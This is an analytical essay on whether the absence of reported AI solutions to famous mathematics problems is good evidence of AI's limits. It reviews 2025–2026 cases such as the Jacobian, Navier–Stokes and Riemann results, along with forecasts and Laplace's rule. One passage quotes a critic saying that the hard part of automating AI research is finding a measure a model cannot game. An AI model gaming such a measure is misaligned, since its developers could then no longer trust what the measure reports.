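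Yudkowsky's argument can hold without the claim about frequency, as long as enough people had picked out the problem beforehand. Until November, he says, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Solving a problem chosen in advance largely removes that doubt. Suppose a person gives a 20% probability to the view that AI can solve half of the great open problems, and 80% to the view that it can solve one in 20. If there are hundreds of such problems, AI will solve some of them under either view, so news that it has solved one should hardly change the person's mind. But AI is ten times as likely to solve a particular problem, named beforehand, if the first view is right. Solving that problem should raise the 20% to about 71%.

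That is a conclusion about mathematics. Yudkowsky goes further and expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the company does not yet have a bomb, but the same process may soon lead to one. The comparison is shrewd because enriching uranium to 15% is already most of the work of reaching 90%.

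Marcus gives the best short case that mathematics is special. Alpöge and Claude could rely on Lean and its library, Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people or more wrote over several years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and answers there are much harder to check. This reminds Marcus of 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using methods that turned out to have little use elsewhere. Williams also thinks models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

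Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that checkable answers were a large part of the success, but they differ over how far that success will spread. The most important case is AI research itself, and Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the success will spread to it. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who writes in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that there is "very little evidence" that current AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts that this limits what AI can do for mathematics, where the aim is understanding. But he says AI companies care less about theory. They want changes that make training cheaper or models better, and they can measure whether a change works.

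Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that finding a measure that a model cannot game is most of the difficulty. Patel answered that developers already have such a measure for the first stage of training, namely how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This is a good answer for that stage, but testing an idea there can require an expensive training run, whereas Lean can check a proof step with little computation. A model can also predict text very well and still be useless at editing video. Patel's argument therefore supports faster progress in training more strongly than it supports the broad abilities he expects to follow.

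Another way to play down the proof is to say that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than people thought. According to Häggström, Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, conceded this but replied that finding far more efficient ways to build AI might then also be easier than people think. An error about one problem does not show that people are wrong about the other, but it does make it unwise to rely on expert opinion about what is too difficult for AI. Anyone who takes comfort from the remaining unsolved problems is relying on that opinion.

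Direct measurements are better evidence about AI research than any theorem. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from the company's own use of AI. Patel's essay appeared on 13 November, a week before Alpöge announced his proof.

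## How the inference fared in 2025 and 2026

People were drawing conclusions from AI's lack of discoveries long before any model came close to a Millennium problem. In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, on 8 August 2023, Patel asked Amodei what he made of models having memorised "basically the entire corpus of human knowledge" without making one connection that led to a discovery. Patel suggested that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things caused the same symptom and see that this pointed to a cure. He was asking a question rather than making an argument, but the question is puzzling only to someone who expects that a capable model's discoveries would have come to light.

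Respondents disagreed about which step in the reporting chain was to blame. Amodei thought the models were not yet skilled enough, although he put them "just on the cusp" in biology, where knowing many facts matters most. The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that the models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (February 2025), where he noted that Patel had received no good answers. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast website blamed elicitation, arguing that chatting with one copy of an unchanging model with almost no context is a poor way to get new knowledge out of it.

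Others drew the conclusion outright. In February 2025 Cole Wyeth wrote in an online post that language models "have never done anything important". Abram Demski, an AI researcher, quoted the post and asked for counterexamples. The strongest one offered was Google DeepMind's FunSearch. Its language model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. One participant objected that the language model was only a component of a larger system. Another reasoned that if models could produce insights as reliably as scientists do, everyone would probably have heard about huge changes in how scientists work. Wyeth did name a test that models could pass, which was to prove any open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose.

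Patel asked the question again in April 2025, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern took it up that year in *LLM Daydreaming*. Tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since November 2022, so there ought to have been at least a few major insights. Gwern's explanation was that models, unlike human researchers, cannot learn from what they have just worked out and do no background thinking between questions. Gwern sketched a remedy in which one model keeps looking for links between random pairs of facts and another judges whether the results are interesting, at up to 20 times the usual cost. Patel was still complaining in 2026 that models learn little on the job, so they evidently made that year's discoveries without much ability to learn from their own work.

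All these arguments were about discoveries in general. The Millennium version has the same structure but is easier to judge because everybody can agree on what would refute it.

### Two conjectures fall

An internal OpenAI model passed Wyeth's test in May 2026, 15 months after his post, by disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place n dots on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* gives the example of nine dots, which form eight such pairs in a straight line and 12 in a three-by-three grid. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that a grid with finer spacing is close to the best arrangement for large n. More precisely, he conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. The model found an infinite family of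 arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε.

OpenAI was testing a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and this was the one it solved. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) attributes the success to methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in such problems did not usually use. Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked the argument and gave a shorter version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

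One of them, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far". In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Litt was puzzled that AI was not already making big discoveries, since it has superhuman knowledge of mathematics and cannot get tired. Patel had asked the same question almost three years earlier, and Litt was raising it again just as the absence of reported solutions was ending.

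The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures roughly how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible close to any given point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map must then reverse the whole map.

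On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample, found by Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. The map is therefore not reversible. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates an infinite family of further counterexamples to 20 July and a geometric explanation to 23 July. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

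### "No model can do this today"

The Jacobian case is the most damaging one for the argument from silence, because Fable 5 was a public model, which Anthropic had released 40 days earlier, on 9 June. The main reason for trusting enthusiasts' silence was that a public model's ability to solve a famous problem could stay hidden only if everybody who had used it to solve one kept quiet. Fable 5's ability stayed hidden for those 40 days apparently because nobody had got it to solve this problem.

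Slow checking cannot explain the delay. Anybody can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, told Roytburg that the Lean check was complete by the time he woke up the next morning. That leaves the attempt and success steps. If each serious attempt had a 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would all fail 37% of the time, and a conjecture that nobody had resolved in 87 years may not have attracted a hundred attempts in 40 days. Alpöge credits Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, with suggesting the conjecture to him. Zucker writes in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that Claude produced the counterexample while Alpöge was watching the World Cup final.

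Other people had similar successes soon after the news came out. Zucker describes how Dmitry Rybin, a recent PhD graduate, sent four messages to a public OpenAI model and used it to refute a conjecture about the cost of sending goods through a network without splitting shipments. The conjecture had been open for about 30 years.

People who relied on chatbots for news of AI's discoveries could easily have missed the Jacobian counterexample. Two days after the announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found" and asked for a source. A chatbot may not know about discoveries made after its training data ends.

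The table counts the days on which a capable model existed but the public had heard of no solution. Each figure is a minimum.

| Result | A capable model existed by | Announced | Days of misleading silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 | 19 July | 40 |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September, when the agents had a proof | 8 September | 3 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 15 November, when Alpöge and Claude had a proof | 20 November | 5 |

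Between 1 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and 7 September 2026, a sceptic could have said once a day, 1,377 times in all, that no AI could settle the Navier–Stokes problem. As far as anyone knows, they would have been wrong only on the last three days, and right 99.8% of the time. Someone who said each day that no public model could settle the Jacobian conjecture would have been wrong on 40 days out of 1,326, and right 97% of the time.

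These scores make the inference look more useful than it is. Most of the days on which it was correct fall in 2023 and 2024, when it was clear without the inference that chatbots could not do research mathematics. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that models were only beginning to prove relatively simple theorems and sometimes made "really dumb mistakes". The inference is useful only when there is real doubt about what models can do. From Fable 5's release until the day of Alpöge's announcement, the inference was wrong about the Jacobian conjecture every time.

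The scores are also upper limits, because older models may have been capable too. After the unit distance disproof, Xiao Ma got the same result from the public ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, though with the hint that the conjecture was false. For the Jacobian conjecture, the evidence is only indirect. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows that very elementary mathematics is enough to find one. This makes it more believable that a weaker model could have done so, but people had the same mathematics for 87 years and did not find a counterexample.

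Earlier models can still be tested fairly on the conjecture. As Cook's exchange suggests, a model whose training data ends before July 2026 has not seen the answer. A tester could turn off such a model's internet access and ask it to settle the conjecture without revealing whether it is true or false. If a model released in 2025 succeeded, the period in which the absence of a reported solution was misleading would grow from 40 days to more than six months.

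### "None will soon"

The inference can be right about what models can do today and badly wrong about what they can do next month. In February 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". Part of its evidence was that no major mathematics journal had published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of a language model, and that no AI proof would have caused a stir if a human had written it. The lack of journal papers was weak evidence, because journals typically take six months or more to review a proof. The lack of such proofs was better evidence about what models could do in February, but OpenAI's model produced an impressive proof in May.

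Some experts had more specific reasons for caution. Castelvecchi reported in May that models could write proofs of at most three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that its internal models might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred was beyond them. In July Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because it tends to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. These arguments were better than inferring limits from the absence of reported solutions, because they identified a measurable weakness, but they went out of date almost as quickly. Four months after Buzzard's remark, Alpöge and Claude had a far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and verification in Lean had ruled out any gaps.

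In August, after Claude improved the bound on the zeta function's zeros, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". James Maynard, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, saw "no pathway for any of these approaches" to reach the hypothesis itself. His judgement has held up, because the November proof adapted a different argument. But he was judging only one route, and a reader who took his comment as a forecast about the hypothesis would have been surprised within about 14 weeks.

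The table below lists Metaculus forecasts about timing. The first three rows are medians from November 2025, and the last two are forecasts that Mowshowitz describes.

| Forecast made in | Event | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Next Millennium problem solved | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| November 2025 | Yang–Mills problem solved | May 2052 | Existence proved in September 2026, mass gap open |
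| November 2025 | Riemann hypothesis solved | December 2059 | November 2026 |
| July 2026 | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2040s | November 2026 |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Riemann hypothesis solved | 2035 | November 2026 |

Only 21 people had made the 2059 forecast, so the comparison between rows is rough. Still, the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis moved about 24 years closer in one year. A forecaster who noticed this drift and expected it to continue should have moved the date much closer immediately.

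Other forecasts did better. In July 2025, traders in the play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave a 55% chance that AI would solve one between 2025 and 2029. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* showed 58% in January 2025, after it had closed to new forecasts. Its 182 forecasters were more optimistic than the 61 on the same site who later settled on 2031.

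Expectations could also be too high. In August 2026 the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, whom METR's *Q* (2026) quotes as an extreme case, predicted at least a million newly proved conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year, and answers to about 99% of current questions. OpenAI's October release of 372 results fell far short of that pace.

### Forty-five months without a solution

The simplest way to turn a long silence into a forecast is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s out of n trials, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next one as

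(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial and that, before the first trial, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. No AI solved a Millennium problem in the 45 months from December 2022 to August 2026. Treating each month as a trial gives a chance of 1/47, or about 2%, for September 2026, when OpenAI's agents settled Navier–Stokes. The rule gives a chance of about 0.3% that AI would solve Millennium problems in at least two of the three months after August, as it did in September and November.

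A single surprise would not show that the rule was a bad guide, because unlikely things happen. But the rule assumes that the chance of success stays constant, and the models of August 2026 were far stronger than those of December 2022. Most of the 45 failures came from weaker models, so they were poor evidence of what newer ones could do.

Amodei described the underlying pattern in the 2023 interview with the example of models learning to add. They seem to succeed suddenly, but the probability they assign to the right answer has been rising for a long time, from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. Someone who checks only whether the answers are right sees only failures during most of that rise.

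The same thing can happen with a monthly chance of solving a Millennium problem. The table compares a constant 2% chance with a hypothetical one that doubles every three months and reaches 10% in August 2026.

| | Constant 2% | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no solution in 45 months | 40% | 61% |
| Chance of a solution in September 2026 | 2% | 13% |
| Chance of a solution between September and November | 6% | 41% |

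The long silence is more probable in the second case than in the first, even though a solution in September is six times as likely in the second. So the silence would not have helped anyone decide between the two cases, and if anything it favoured the one in which a solution was close. It was good evidence only against a high chance of a solution throughout the period.

Despite this fault, the rule gave AI a higher chance of success than some people did. After n months without a solution, it gives a k/(n + 1 + k) chance of one in the next k months. At the end of 2025, after 37 months, it gave a 12/50, or 24%, chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem during 2026. At about the same time, traders in *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* gave a 13% chance that AI would solve at least one problem from a much longer list by the end of 2026.

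A forecaster can see a trend only in problems that AI solves often enough. METR looked for one on 14 August 2026 and found the Millennium problems and David Hilbert's list of 1900 too sparse to be useful. AI had helped to solve three problems that year across five well-known lists, which METR called weak evidence of acceleration. Larger collections suggested more acceleration. Solutions to Erdős problems seemed to be speeding up, although their dates were unreliable, and mathematicians posted 743 new combinatorics papers online in July, compared with 377 in January. METR warned that its conclusions covered only public discoveries and that companies might well be making others, and by 5 September OpenAI's agents had their Navier–Stokes proof.

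### The four problems still open

The Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, P versus NP and the Yang–Mills mass gap have no reported solution as of 5 December 2026. Given how soon people announced solutions to other problems, the lack of an announcement is still good evidence that nobody has been withholding a proof of either of the first two since the summer. A proof of the mass gap might take longer to appear, because experts would probably have to agree on what counts as one. A developer with a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems might never publish it.

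It is much less certain whether any existing model could solve one of them. OpenAI cut short its September search on these problems, and no developer has published a failed search as large as the one that succeeded on Navier–Stokes. In the Jacobian case, 40 days without a reported solution turned out to be weak evidence of inability, even though the conjecture was famous, the model was public and anybody could check the answer. A few months without a solution therefore cannot be strong evidence when the model is internal and the problem may need thousands of agents. It should lower a person's belief that a model could solve the problem by only a few percentage points.

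Forecasts for the next year depend heavily on which problems and months the forecaster counts. The Hodge conjecture alone has gone 48 months without an AI solution, so Laplace's rule gives a 12/61 chance, or about 20%, of one in the next 12 months. Counting all the open problems together since the start of September gives 16 monthly trials (six in September, five in October and five in November) with two successes. The rule then gives each remaining problem a 17% chance per month and an 81% chance over the year.

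Neither figure is very reliable. The first gives failures from 2023 as much weight as those from last month. The second is right only if the remaining problems are as easy for AI as the two it has solved, but OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes because it looked like the best prospect. A sensible estimate probably lies between the two figures, and it has to come from evidence about the problems and the models, because both calculations use the same absence of reported solutions.

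Traders seem to have moved from inferring too much from the lack of solutions towards inferring too much from one solution. After the Riemann proof pushed up the price of a bet on P versus NP being resolved before 2028, the same market gave a 16% chance of a verified resolution in the last 37 days of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this too high, but thinks the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. The Riemann proof makes a proof for P versus NP more likely because it shows what models can do with expert help, but it does not supply the ideas that P versus NP still needs.

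Progress on neighbouring problems is a better clue, and it preceded both of this year's solutions. Before September, the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told Scientific American that "the natural path to Navier-Stokes would be to go through Euler", and Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI's agents all took that route. But the public learned of the forced Euler result only about 12 hours before the Navier–Stokes proof, which left almost no time to use the clue. There was more warning for the Riemann hypothesis, because Alpöge built on a result that OpenAI had announced 45 days before his own announcement, but the Metaculus forecast was still 2035.

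By this standard, three problems deserve more attention than the lack of reported solutions suggests: P versus NP, where an AI has already disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and the two conjectures on which OpenAI reportedly has partial results. Two cases are too few to show how often such partial progress leads to a full solution. The August bound on the zeta function's zeros was also impressive, but it did not come close to producing the proof.
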